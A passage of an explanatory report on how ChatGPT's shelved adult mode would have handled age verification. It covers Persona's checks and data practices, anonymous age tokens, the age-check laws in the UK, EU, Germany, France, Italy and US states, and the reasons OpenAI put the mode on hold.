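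Song wrote that more than 99% of matches against watchlists and lists of political figures are false, and that 20 watchlist entries cause over 40% of the false matches. The people wrongly matched probably share a name with someone on a list. A date of birth from an ID check could help OpenAI clear them, but neither company has said whether OpenAI uses it that way.

Celeste published Song's answers as Persona's position and repeatedly pointed out that outsiders couldn't check them. Outsiders can't see what a server stores. But Song made specific claims that he knew Celeste would publish. For example, he said the OpenAI watchlist service contains no code for processing biometrics, a claim that an audit or a leak could disprove.

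When Celeste asked which of Persona's other selfie checks were active for OpenAI, Song replied only about the watchlist service and the screening of political figures. He did not say what makes a face a "suspicious entity" or whether Persona runs that test on people proving their age. By Celeste's count, he answered six of the researchers' 18 questions, partly answered three and left nine unanswered.

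### Persona's account of the exposure

Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, writes in *Post-incident review* that an engineer created the test site on February 4 and allowed source maps to make debugging easier. Persona's security team learned of the researchers' post at 5:10 p.m. on February 16 and took the site down 24 minutes later. According to Harris, the government domain had never served a federal customer and held no customer data. He adds that browsers already download functionally identical code from Persona's normal dashboard.

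The researchers did not report finding anyone's selfie or ID, so the two sides agree on the main point. Harris also admits that Persona had no clear policy on source maps for test sites, had no automatic scan for exposed ones, and had judged the risk too narrowly, without considering how the exposure would look to outsiders. Persona now prohibits public source maps on all its sites and is adding filters to block them.

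The name of the test site, "onyx", caused a separate scare because Immigration and Customs Enforcement had bought a surveillance product called Fivecast ONYX. Persona says the engineer named the site after a Pokémon. Celeste can't verify that but found no reference to Fivecast or immigration enforcement in the code. Some of Persona's staff received threats, and Celeste removed the names of individual employees from the original post.

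The episode is better evidence of how careful Persona is than of how it uses ChatGPT users' data. Persona handles passports, yet it left readable code on a public server for up to 12 days, and outsiders noticed before it did. That doesn't show that its production systems are weak, but users have to trust Persona to delete their pictures on time.

Persona's statement that it had no federal customers also dates from February. Press reports called the server government-authorized, but Persona was then still seeking approval under FedRAMP, the US program that assesses cloud services for federal agencies. It had that approval by May, as Kozyra (2026) announced in *Persona attains FedRAMP® Moderate Authorization status*. Song had told Celeste that Persona was pursuing contracts only to secure government employees' accounts. In Kozyra's announcement, Persona offers agencies a wider range of uses,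 including checks on people enrolling for benefits. None of this gives an agency access to OpenAI's data, but Persona's government business may grow well beyond what Song described.

Discord had already ended its test. According to Biometric Update's *Discord apologizes for Persona snafu, delays global age verification rollout*, chief technology officer Stanislav Vishnevskiy said Discord now requires facial age estimation to run entirely on the user's device, a standard Persona "did not meet". If OpenAI uses Persona's standard product, ChatGPT users' selfies are sent to Persona's servers, which Discord's rule forbids. Song has said Persona also offers on-device age checks. If OpenAI switched to them, there would be no uploaded selfie to delete, though people who needed the ID check would still have to send a document.

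### How Discord's ID images leaked

Discord had reason to be cautious, having disclosed in October 2025 that hackers had accessed the government IDs of about 70,000 of its users. The IDs came from 5CA, an outside company that handled customer support. According to Biometric Update's *Persona pushes back against fears its age assurance tech isn’t secure*, people had submitted the images in appeals over their age, and the leak did not come from the company running Discord's age checks.

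An automated age check can delete an ID within seconds, but a person has to review an appeal and may need to come back to it. The ID image can end up attached to a support ticket in another company's system, under that company's rules. The Discord breach also exposed some users' IP addresses and limited billing information, which made it easier to connect an ID with an account.

ChatGPT has a similar weak point, because people who run out of attempts at the ID check have to contact OpenAI's support staff. OpenAI's seven-day promise applies to what Persona collects during verification, so it would not clearly cover a copy of a passport that someone attached to a support message. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company collects the contents of users' messages and may share personal data with customer service companies. Persona asks people who contact it about privacy not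 to send copies of their ID.

Discord stressed that the attack was "not a breach of Discord", but the hackers still had people's IDs. This shows why checking Persona's security alone isn't enough. OpenAI would have to keep ID images out of every other company's systems, or make sure those companies delete them too.

### What an adult setting would add

Passing an age check reveals little about someone, since many adults take it only to correct a wrong prediction of their age. With Naughty chats, the same account would have held proof of age, a record that its owner had turned on sexual language, and whatever they went on to write.

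A sexual conversation would be more sensitive in an account that also contains a name, an email address, payment details and a verified date of birth than in an anonymous one, because those details together identify the user. OpenAI would almost certainly have stored whether the setting was on, since the app has to remember it between visits. A leaked list of accounts with the setting on could harm people even if it included no messages, particularly where families or employers would punish an interest in erotica.

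If OpenAI had required everyone who wanted "Naughty chats" to prove their age through a verification process used only for that setting, Persona could have inferred that they wanted the setting, though it would not have seen their chats.

Users' chats would have stayed with OpenAI, which keeps conversations until the user deletes them, then removes them within 30 days unless it has a legal, safety or security reason to keep them longer. The 30-day limit also doesn't apply to chats that OpenAI has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account for training. It deletes Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history, within 30 days, with similar exceptions. OpenAI may share information about people's use of ChatGPT with authorities or other third parties, for example to comply with the law or protect someone's safety.

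OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) has much the same terms. It also allows OpenAI to personalize ads for people on the Free and Go plans, subject to their settings. The European policy specifies that this personalization can draw on past chats if the user consents.

Two users have filed a proposed class action alleging that staff at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. The case is not about age checks, and the allegation is unproven. If reviewers do read some conversations, people writing erotica would have more reason than most users to object.

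### How double anonymity works

Double anonymity means proving age without the age checker learning which service the person wants to use or the service learning who the person is. Some countries require it for pornography sites. Song has endorsed part of the idea, according to Biometric Update, saying that if Persona briefly has to know who someone is, it ideally "should NOT know what you're doing".

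In ChatGPT's current age check, Persona knows it is checking someone for OpenAI, and OpenAI adds the result to a particular account.

A one-time age token can separate the two. In one common design, it works as follows:

1. The user proves their age to an independent checker with an ID or a selfie. The request doesn't mention ChatGPT.
2. The user's phone generates a long random number, which will serve as the token, and disguises it using a second random number.
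3. The checker signs the disguised number with a digital key that it uses only for people over 18, then deletes the selfie or ID.
4. The phone removes the disguise. The signature is now valid for the original number, which the checker has never seen.
5. The phone gives the number and signature to ChatGPT, which verifies them with the checker's public key. It doesn't need to contact the checker.
6. ChatGPT unlocks the setting and records the token as used, so that nobody can use it again.

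Cryptographers call the signature in the third step a blind signature. In a version based on the RSA system, the checker publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. If the token is m and the disguise is r, the phone sends

m × rᵉ mod n,

where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. The checker raises this to the power d and returns the result. The three numbers are chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number. The returned value therefore equals mᵈ × r mod n, and the phone can cancel r to leave the signature, mᵈ. ChatGPT raises the signature to the power e and checks that it gets m.

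In an example with small numbers, n = 33, e = 3, d = 7, the token is 5 and the disguise is 2. The phone calculates 5 × 2³ = 40 and sends the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 7. The checker raises 7 to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. The phone divides by 2 to get the signature, 14. ChatGPT calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. This matches the token, so the signature is valid.

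The checker saw only 7 and 28, and ChatGPT saw only 5 and 14. Even if they later compared records, they couldn't use these numbers to connect the two visits, because another token with a different disguise could also have produced the 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long and add safeguards against forged tokens.

Single-use tokens prevent different services from tracking a person by comparing tokens, and a token that someone shares opens only one account. An adult can still get a token and give it to a teenager, and anonymity makes that adult harder to trace.

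The mathematics also doesn't hide when someone gets and uses a token, or from which internet address. If someone gets one at 9:00 and uses it at 9:01 from the same address, the two companies could link the two events by comparing their logs. Collecting several tokens in advance reduces that risk. Many services must also accept the tokens, because if ChatGPT were the only one, the checker would know where every token would be used.

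Persona's Relay product offers some of this protection. According to Persona's *Controller Privacy Policy* (2026), the business receives a result such as "pass/fail", and Persona deletes all the supporting data after handling the request. With Relay, OpenAI would not have to receive a date of birth. But Persona presumably knows which business requested the check, because it sends that business the result. Relay doesn't match OpenAI's description of its current check, in which OpenAI receives a date of birth or predicted age.

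### What a token would leave exposed

One-time tokens would mainly hide the link between a person's ID and their use of ChatGPT. The table assumes that the checker still holds some pictures when the leak happens.

| What leaks | With the current check | With one-time tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The age checker's records | Faces or IDs of people who use ChatGPT | Faces or IDs, with no sign of which service each person uses |
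| OpenAI's account records | Names, email addresses, settings and verified dates of birth | The same, without the dates of birth from the age check |
| Stored chats | Conversations connected to an account | No change |

An anonymous age token can't make a named account anonymous. Anyone who pays for ChatGPT by card has given OpenAI billing details, and many people sign up with an email address that contains their name. If these users turned on Naughty chats with an anonymous token, OpenAI would still store the setting and the conversations under their accounts.

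Users may also be identifiable from their conversations, even without account details, if they write about their job, town and marriage. In Zaman and Garimella's study, a language model could often infer users' gender and country from their chats. Deleting chats or using Temporary Chat would protect such users' privacy more than a better age check would.

Tokens would most help adults whose accounts have no real name attached, such as a free account opened with a separate email address. If ChatGPT wrongly classified one of these adults as a teenager, they would currently have to send Persona an image of their face or passport to get the adult version. With a token, they could prove they were over 18 without either company learning who owns the account.

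## What the law requires of a gate for sexual content

OpenAI could choose between a fallback check and proof of age from everyone only where the law allowed both. No regulator is known to have ruled on Naughty chats before OpenAI shelved adult mode, so how these laws apply to the setting is a matter of interpretation. Lawmakers mostly had pornography websites in mind, so much depends on whether a law also covers sexual text that a chatbot writes for one person.

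### Why UK law leaves out erotic text

The UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* requires services that publish or display pornography to use age checks to keep children away from it. The Act defines pornography as content whose sole or main purpose appears to be sexual arousal. It treats material from an automated tool as the provider's own, even if the tool made it in response to a prompt and only one user sees it. OpenAI would therefore not have been exempt just because ChatGPT conversations are private.

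The age-check duty for pornographic content in the UK's Online Safety Act doesn't apply to content that "consists only of text", with or without emoji, symbols or a GIF that isn't itself pornographic. A written sex scene is exempt however explicit it is, and the strings for Naughty chats mention only "language". On the plain wording of the Act, OpenAI could probably have offered the setting in the UK without any age check under this duty.

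Some statements by Ofcom, the UK regulator that enforces the Act, can give the opposite impression. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) tells services with AI tools that can generate pornographic material to use "highly effective" age checks. Only a note at the end limits this to images, video and audio. Three weeks before the strings appeared, Ofcom (2026) wrote that private conversations with a chatbot could fall under the pornography rules, without mentioning the exemption. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) is clearer because it refers to "pornographic images, video or audio".

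Speech could easily have taken the setting outside the exemption. If ChatGPT read an erotic story aloud, its output would no longer be only text, and Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025) counts audio as a form of pornography. According to Engadget, OpenAI's spokesperson had ruled out pornographic audio, images and video. These exclusions match the boundary in UK law exactly, but that may be a coincidence, since a company could have many reasons to avoid making pornographic pictures.

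OpenAI could have relaxed ChatGPT's limits on sexual text, but it would have had to keep strict limits on the image generator. Under the guidance, companies should check whether a general-purpose tool can produce pornography, even if they didn't intend it to. They can stay outside the rules by blocking certain prompts, filtering the results, removing pornography from the training data and testing how well these safeguards work.

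The Act also has duties for services that let users share content and for search services, but neither set clearly requires an age gate for erotic text. A chatbot can fall into the first group if it works in group chats and into the second if it searches several websites. The Act leaves text-only pornography out of its most serious category of content harmful to children, and the duties on search services don't require highly effective age checks.

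Ofcom applies the pornography rules to chatbots. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* reports an investigation into the age checks of Novi, a company whose AI characters had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users in late 2025. A decision against Novi would matter for a setting like Naughty chats only if the decision concerned text alone.

Parliament has since given ministers powers that could change the legal position. In *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, the law firm Stephenson Harwood expects the government to use two Acts passed in April 2026 to regulate chatbots more strictly. One of them, the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, lets ministers require specified internet services to keep children away from particular features. If ministers can specify chatbots, they could put an age limit on sexual roleplay without changing the exemption for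 text.

The other Act, the Crime and Policing Act, deals with illegal content. *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) announced a consultation on using the Act's powers, open from December 8, 2026 to January 26, 2027. Its examples of illegal content are child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent and encouragement of suicide. Ordinary erotica for adults is legal, so these proposals would not by themselves require an age check for it.

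### What "highly effective" would demand

If Naughty chats had included pictures or speech, it would have needed an age check that is "highly effective" at telling children from adults. The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate. Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) gives technical accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness as the criteria for a check, and lists seven methods that can meet the standard. These are face scans, photo ID, open banking, credit cards, mobile network checks, digital identity services and estimates based on an email address.

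| ChatGPT's method | Ofcom's position | Difficulty for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stated date of birth | Cannot be highly effective | A false date gets a minor in |
| Age prediction | Not among the seven methods | OpenAI has published no error rates |
| Selfie used to estimate age | Can be highly effective | Ofcom expects a threshold above 18, and OpenAI hasn't published its own |
| ID matched to a selfie | Can be highly effective | People who can't take a selfie may upload an ID alone, which leaves nothing to match |

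Age prediction has problems with timing as well as accuracy. In January 2025, Ofcom rejected age prediction based on behavior for services dedicated to pornography because a child has to use the service for a while before the software can estimate their age. It accepted that the method could in theory help on services that children may use, such as social media, but found too little evidence to add it to the list. ChatGPT is closer to social media in this respect, so Ofcom has not ruled out age prediction for services like it.

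By July 2026 Ofcom had become stricter. It told services that use age inference to replace it or add one of the listed methods, unless they had reliable evidence that their own system was highly effective. Ofcom has also called its doubts about inference long-standing and serious, and is investigating TikTok.

Ofcom expects a service to protect users as children until the software has determined that they are adults, even if they have declared an adult age. ChatGPT doesn't seem to work that way, judging by Common Sense Media's week-long test of accounts registered to adults. If ChatGPT accepts an adult birth date until enough behavior contradicts it, its prediction system would not meet this condition.

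The reported 12% false acceptance rate doesn't necessarily rule the method out, since Ofcom accepts face scans in principle even though Persona's passed 21% of minors in Australia at a threshold of 18. The two rates come from different groups of minors, so they can't be used to judge which method is better. But they show why Ofcom wants a higher threshold for face scans, and why a method's inclusion on the list doesn't mean that every way of using it is approved.

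Five of the nine social media services Ofcom studied asked for a check only when someone tried to reach adult material. The other four inferred everyone's age first and asked for proof in doubtful cases. These approaches are close to the two likely designs for Naughty chats. Ofcom accepts the first approach, and the companies that use it said they chose it partly to collect less data, since few of their users ever take a check. Even so, four of the five used face scans without setting a threshold above the legal age.

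In the UK, a version of Naughty chats with pictures or speech would therefore probably have had to check the age of everyone who turned it on, using a selfie, an ID or another listed method. People who left it off would not have needed to prove their age for this setting. Age prediction could still have been used as an additional safeguard. The UK's data protection regulator takes a similar view of age limits at 13. It accepts profiling to find younger children who got past a strong age gate, but not to make up for a weak one.

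A text-only setting also wouldn't trigger the Act's requirement that OpenAI publish a summary of the methods it used and how it used them. That summary would have resolved the question that the app's strings left open.

### The EU's five criteria

If minors can use an online platform, the EU's Digital Services Act requires the platform to protect their privacy, safety and security. The law defines an online platform as a service that stores information for its users and spreads it to the public. A private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't obviously fit that definition, so this requirement may not cover Naughty chats.

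Lueks and colleagues conclude that even where the rules apply, age checks are recommended and perhaps politically expected, but not strictly required. The law also doesn't oblige platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor. For very large platforms and search engines, it lists age checks as one possible way to reduce serious risks. ChatGPT's web search could bring OpenAI under those provisions without making each erotic reply a regulated publication.

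The European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors set five criteria for age checks. The table applies them to what is publicly known about ChatGPT's system. The weaknesses it lists are interpretations, not a regulator's findings.

| Criterion | What a check must do | Likely weakness in ChatGPT's system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Place people correctly above or below the age limit | Prediction reportedly took 12% of minors for adults |
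| Reliability | Work continuously in real conditions, using trustworthy data | Some accounts can't start the Persona check |
| Robustness | Resist attempts by minors to get around it | A false birth date seems to work for at least a week |
| Non-intrusiveness | Use only the age data it strictly needs | OpenAI may receive a full date of birth |
| Non-discrimination | Avoid putting any group at a disadvantage | Face estimates differ by skin tone, and some adults have no ID |

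If several methods work equally well, a platform has to choose the least intrusive one. Age prediction isn't necessarily less intrusive than a selfie check. It needs no picture, but it uses the activity of everyone on ChatGPT, while a selfie check for one setting would affect only the people who wanted that setting. However, OpenAI already runs prediction to protect teenagers, so reusing the result might add little intrusion.

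For pornography, the Commission prefers age verification to age estimation, which it accepts mainly as a supplement or a temporary substitute. If the guidelines applied to Naughty chats, age prediction alone would probably not be enough. A selfie might be acceptable temporarily, but an ID or a digital proof of age would better fit the Commission's preference.

EU data protection law limits how intrusive an age check can be. Lueks and colleagues explain that adult content can justify a stronger check than a low-risk service can, provided the company uses techniques that protect privacy. In their view, the law favors pseudonymous age tokens, or an age estimate made only once or on the user's device, over central databases of identity documents.

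The EU's broadcasting directive also requires countries to protect minors from harmful programs and videos, and lists age checks as one way to do it. It covers audiovisual services, so it is mostly irrelevant to written chats.

### Stricter rules in Germany, France and Italy

Germany allows providers to offer pornography online only to closed user groups that effectively exclude minors. According to Lueks and colleagues, the provider must reliably identify each member and then authenticate that person at every visit. For milder content that might impair a child's development, such as material rated 16 and over, a lighter check or parental-control software can be enough.

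German law can treat writing as pornography, whereas the UK's duty exempts it. Naughty chats would therefore have needed a closed group in Germany only if it was explicit enough. Swearing and a suggestive tone would not be pornography, but detailed sex scenes written to arouse the reader might be.

Behavioral prediction could not create such a group, because it doesn't identify anyone or confirm who is using the account today. Persona's ID check would come closer, but OpenAI checks a person once and then trusts the account, so a child who picked up a parent's tablet could open the setting. OpenAI would have needed something like a fresh login or a face check each time someone used Naughty chats.

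German law also requires digital services to allow anonymous or pseudonymous use where that is technically feasible and reasonable. Lueks and colleagues point out that age checks tied to user accounts may conflict with this rule. OpenAI could have reduced the conflict by accepting proof of age from a checker that didn't pass on the user's name.

Lavermicocca and colleagues compared European rules and found that France's technical standard and Italy's guidelines both require at least one age check with double anonymity. Other authorities treat double anonymity as good practice but don't formally require it.

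ChatGPT's current check doesn't meet that requirement, because Persona knows it is working for OpenAI. In Italy, ChatGPT may ask for both a selfie and an ID, but Persona still knows the check is for OpenAI. OpenAI could have kept Persona's check and added an anonymous option, since the rule requires only one.

France also explicitly forbids websites to tie an age check to a user's account on the site, according to Lavermicocca and colleagues. This condition fits ChatGPT even less well, because OpenAI records the result in the user's account. Under that rule, an adult could not have unlocked Naughty chats once and kept access through a verified ChatGPT account.

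It is unclear whether the French and Italian rules would cover a chatbot's private replies. French criminal law prohibits exposing minors to a pornographic "message" in any medium, which is broad enough to include writing. But both countries designed their technical rules for services that offer pornography to the public, and a general chatbot with one adult setting fits that description poorly.

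### Texas, California and Congress

In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law by six votes to three on June 27, 2025. The law applies to commercial websites on which more than one-third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important public interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny and required the state to show that no less restrictive law would work as well.

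Sexual material almost certainly makes up less than one-third of ChatGPT's content, since most people use it for other things. The exact share is hard to calculate because a chatbot has no fixed collection of pages. A court could count all of ChatGPT's replies, only those produced with the setting on, or none of them, because a private reply isn't published on a website. Counting only Naughty chats would probably push the share above one-third, but the law refers to the website as a whole. The law would be much more likely to cover a companion app built for erotic conversations.

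If the Texas law did apply, age prediction alone probably wouldn't satisfy it. The law accepts digital identification, a government ID or a commercially reasonable method based on transactional data, such as mortgage, education or employment records. Patterns in how someone uses ChatGPT don't resemble those records, and it isn't clear that a face scan would count either. The ruling makes such laws easier for other states to defend, but it doesn't require OpenAI to check anyone's age.

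California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit visual material or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Most written erotica falls into neither category. The law doesn't require companies to check every user's age, although the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites it among the rules that chatbot companies' age checks have to satisfy.

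A second California law, AB 1043, takes effect in January 2027. As signed in October 2025, it requires operating systems to ask for a user's age during setup and pass an age bracket to apps. The developer of an app that receives this signal counts as knowing the user's age range. The signal could help OpenAI keep minors out of a setting like Naughty chats, but it would not prove that a user is an adult, because it is based on the age somebody entered during setup.

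A federal bill, the GUARD Act, would go further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. As introduced, it would require chatbot companies to verify the age of every user with an account, even those who don't want sexual content, and to bar minors from AI companions. Users would have to supply something the company could verify, not just type a birth date, which probably rules out predicting age from behavior alone. The bill will lapse if it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

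### One gate or several

The table applies these laws to the two designs OpenAI most likely considered. The answers are interpretations, except for the exemption in the UK Act.

| Rules | Cover erotic text from ChatGPT? | Would prediction alone be enough? | Proof from everyone who wants the setting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, text only | No | Yes, because the pornography duty requires no check | Not required |
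| UK, with images or audio | Yes | Probably not | Yes, by a method such as a selfie or ID |
| EU guidelines | Unclear | Probably not, if they apply | Yes, preferably by ID or digital proof |
| Germany | Yes, if explicit enough | No | Yes, and authentication at each use |
| France and Italy | Unclear | No, if the rules apply | Yes, with a double-anonymity option |
| Texas | Probably not | Probably not, if the law applies | Yes, by ID or transactional data |
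| California | Only in narrow cases | Yes, because SB 243 requires no check | Not required |

For a text-only setting, OpenAI had the most freedom in the UK and much of the US, where it could probably have let age prediction unlock Naughty chats and kept the selfie as a fallback. That would have been risky in Germany and possibly in France and Italy. Separate gates for different countries would have been the more natural choice, because OpenAI already varies its age checks by country and applying the strictest rules everywhere would have put many adults through checks that their own country's law didn't require.

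The app's notice that "some settings require age verification" doesn't show that OpenAI was responding to a legal duty, because a company can require proof of age for its own reasons.

### What adult websites do in practice

Many pornography sites don't check ages even where the law clearly requires it. Lavermicocca and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Milan started with the 100 most visited adult sites in each of four countries in November 2025. After removing duplicates and services such as dating sites, they opened the remaining 154 sites through a connection in each country and recorded which age checks each site offered.

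| Country | Sites with an age check, of 154 | Face scan | ID | Credit card | Double anonymity offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 69 | 60 | 14 | 28 | 40 |
| France | 38 | 36 | 5 | 0 | 29 |
| Germany | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Italy | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Even in the UK, fewer than half of the sites had a check. Ofcom, however, reports checks on all of the UK's ten most popular pornography sites and most of its top 100. Both findings can be true because the Milan sample includes sites that are popular in the other three countries and may have few British visitors.

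The German result is the most surprising, since Germany's requirement dates from 2002 and is among the strictest. Evidently, a strict law doesn't lead to much age checking by itself. The law's terms may still matter more to OpenAI than to an obscure pornography site, because regulators can easily find OpenAI and it has other business to protect.

Face scans were the most common method in all four countries, and 87% of the UK sites with a check offered one. None of the sites used a national digital identity, despite the attention such systems get in policy debates. The survey also found no site that judged age from a visitor's behavior, so OpenAI would have had little precedent for using prediction as the only gate to sexual content. The method might still work for ChatGPT, since pornography sites usually have little visitor history on which to base a prediction.

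Nine of the 38 French sites with an age check offered no option with double anonymity, although France requires one. Where a site offered one, the researchers had to rely on the provider's description, because users can't see whether the two companies keep their records apart.

Ofcom found that, across the services it studied, an average of 57.8% of users who completed an age check between July and November 2025 were judged to be adults or above a higher age threshold. The rest included minors and probably some adults who looked too young. Some of these adults could have tried another method, since the services offered three on average.

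## Why the adult mode was put on hold and the age checks stayed

OpenAI never had to settle which of these laws applied to Naughty chats, because it put adult mode on hold before launching it anywhere. The age checks kept running, and OpenAI now uses them to decide who gets a restricted version of ChatGPT made for teenagers.

### From a delay to a hold

News of the delay came in the first week of March 2026, little more than a week after Android Authority published the strings. An OpenAI spokesperson told Alex Heath of the publication Sources that the company was postponing the launch to work on things that were "a higher priority for more users right now". Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'* (2026) lists these priorities as gains in intelligence, a better personality, personalization and a more proactive ChatGPT. Reece (2026), in *OpenAI delays adult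 mode*, quotes another part of the statement, in which OpenAI said it still backed "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right.

The quoted statement doesn't mention age checks. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also acknowledged that internal concerns and technical challenges had played a part in the hold, so Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026) was too generous in concluding that the team didn't seem to have hit any roadblocks.

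In mid-March The Wall Street Journal reported some of those concerns. Besides the 12% error rate, it described employees' warnings about compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content, and erotic chats replacing real relationships. OpenAI still intended to launch the mode, but it was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child sexual abuse or sex without consent.

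About ten days later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) dates the report to Wednesday, March 25, while Sriram, writing for Reuters, dates it to Thursday, March 26. OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper that the mode was "on hold" with no release date. It wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. When AFP asked for more, a spokesperson had "nothing further to add" (*OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

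The plan was put "on hold", which leaves room for a return, though headlines called it dropped or abandoned. In September the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the mode had no launch date but that OpenAI hadn't cancelled the idea. ChatGPT could still refuse requests for explicit sexual material. OpenAI doesn't appear to have revived the mode by early December 2026.

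### What the advisers objected to

The best-documented opposition came from OpenAI's own advisers. In January 2026 the company briefed its council on well-being and AI, a group of eight researchers and other experts, about adult mode. The council unanimously warned that erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

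The body of The Decoder's article describes the council pushing back against the mode at a briefing but mentions no vote, although the introduction says the council "voted" against it. A vote wouldn't have bound OpenAI, since *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the members' role as advising, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already told the members that it planned to go ahead with the mode.

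A better age check would have let in fewer minors, but even the strictest check would not have addressed the objection about dependence among adults, because the adults at risk are users it is supposed to admit.

There is some evidence that adults do become attached to chatbots. 404 Media reports that after OpenAI stopped letting users choose older models in August 2025, one person wrote on Reddit that the model they had lost was their only friend. Axios cites research from Brigham Young University's Wheatley Institute that found about one in five American adults had used an AI to simulate a romantic partner. The Reddit post doesn't show how common such attachment is, and the survey figure measures use, not dependence. Neither shows whether permitting explicit text would make attachment or dependence worse.

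OpenAI therefore had a reasonable case when it told the Financial Times that there wasn't yet enough "empirical evidence". But the evidence had been no better in October 2025, when Altman promised erotica by December, or in January, when the company pressed on despite the council's objections. The lack of research alone doesn't explain why OpenAI had decided by March that it needed more evidence.

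### How much depended on the age check

The table lists the reasons OpenAI gave and those reporters attributed to others. The last column is a judgment about what would have remained of each reason if OpenAI could have told every minor from every adult.

| Reason | Who gave it | Would a perfect age check remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Other work mattered more | OpenAI | No |
| Too little research on erotic chats and attachment | OpenAI | No |
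| Users could become dependent | Council and employees | Only for minors |
| Minors could get in | Council and employees | Yes, except where adults share accounts |
| The models also wrote illegal scenes | People familiar with the project | No |
| The business gain was too small for the risk | Investors | Partly |

OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and reversing that proved harder than expected. When engineers used training data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenes of incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out, according to The Next Web. This would have been a problem even if every user were an adult.

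The role of staff opposition is harder to judge. TechRadar, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, left soon after raising concerns about the mode. OpenAI says her departure was unrelated to those concerns. A former senior employee, apparently someone else, told the Financial Times that the issue had contributed to his own departure. Business Today (2026) quotes him from that report as saying, "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family." He was objecting to dependence on AI, which stricter age checks would not have addressed.

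Investors' objections may have been decisive, according to The Next Web. Two people told the Financial Times that some investors questioned risking OpenAI's reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Investors had just seen Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, generate child sexual abuse material. Axios reports that Grok's users could still make sexualized images of people without their consent after xAI issued a fix. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock market listing and had told investors that lawsuits over users' deaths were among the main risks to its business.

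OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week that it put adult mode on hold, and called both projects "side quests", according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* (2026). No one has blamed Sora's closure on errors in age prediction, which makes OpenAI's claim that the decision was about priorities more believable than if it had halted only adult mode.

The age check mattered to the decision to put the adult mode on hold. The Financial Times put its error rate above 10%, and an investor worried about scandal would naturally worry about children reading ChatGPT's erotica. According to heise, the mode depended on working age verification. OpenAI's defense of the software's accuracy isn't much evidence either way, because the company was also using it to protect teenagers and so had reason to defend it regardless.

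But if prediction was the main obstacle, OpenAI could have required proof of age from everyone who wanted the setting. Accounts of the Financial Times report differ on whether that was already the plan. The Next Web says OpenAI relied on prediction "rather than hard identity checks", while Business Today says users would probably have had to verify that they were over 18. If The Next Web is right, OpenAI gave up the mode without trying the obvious fix, which suggests that stricter age checks wouldn't have saved it.

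Age prediction probably explains the postponement from December 2025 better than it explains the later hold. In December, OpenAI talked about identifying teenagers more accurately. By late March, it was talking about users' attachment to ChatGPT and about its core products, and more accurate age checks would not have helped with either.

### The case for the mode

Altman's argument has some merit. ChatGPT's restrictions applied to everyone, including "many users who had no mental health problems", as he wrote in the post that 404 Media quotes. An adult can buy an erotic novel without explaining why. After critics including the investor Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation attacked the plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", and compared the plan to the way society treats R-rated films. Fortune (2025) reports that he also promised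 to keep blocking content that harms others and to treat users in a mental health crisis differently.

Limiting the mode to text at launch was a real safeguard. The worst of the Grok scandal involved fabricated sexual pictures of real people, including children, which a text-only mode could not have produced. Users would also have had to ask for sexual content before the mode produced it.

The comparison with films is weaker on the risk of dependence. A film is the same for everyone and ends after two hours, whereas a chatbot can continue for as long as the user likes and, as A Crítica notes, adapts to the earlier conversation. People can become attached through written conversation alone, so excluding pictures and voice would have done little to address the council's main worry about adults.

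Holding the mode back also has a drawback. Smaller companies already sell erotic chatbots, and Tracey Follows, a futurist Axios interviewed, expects less corporate firms to take the market that OpenAI and its large competitors are leaving. Adults and teenagers who want such conversations can go to those firms, some of which may check ages less carefully than OpenAI would have.

### What the checks do now

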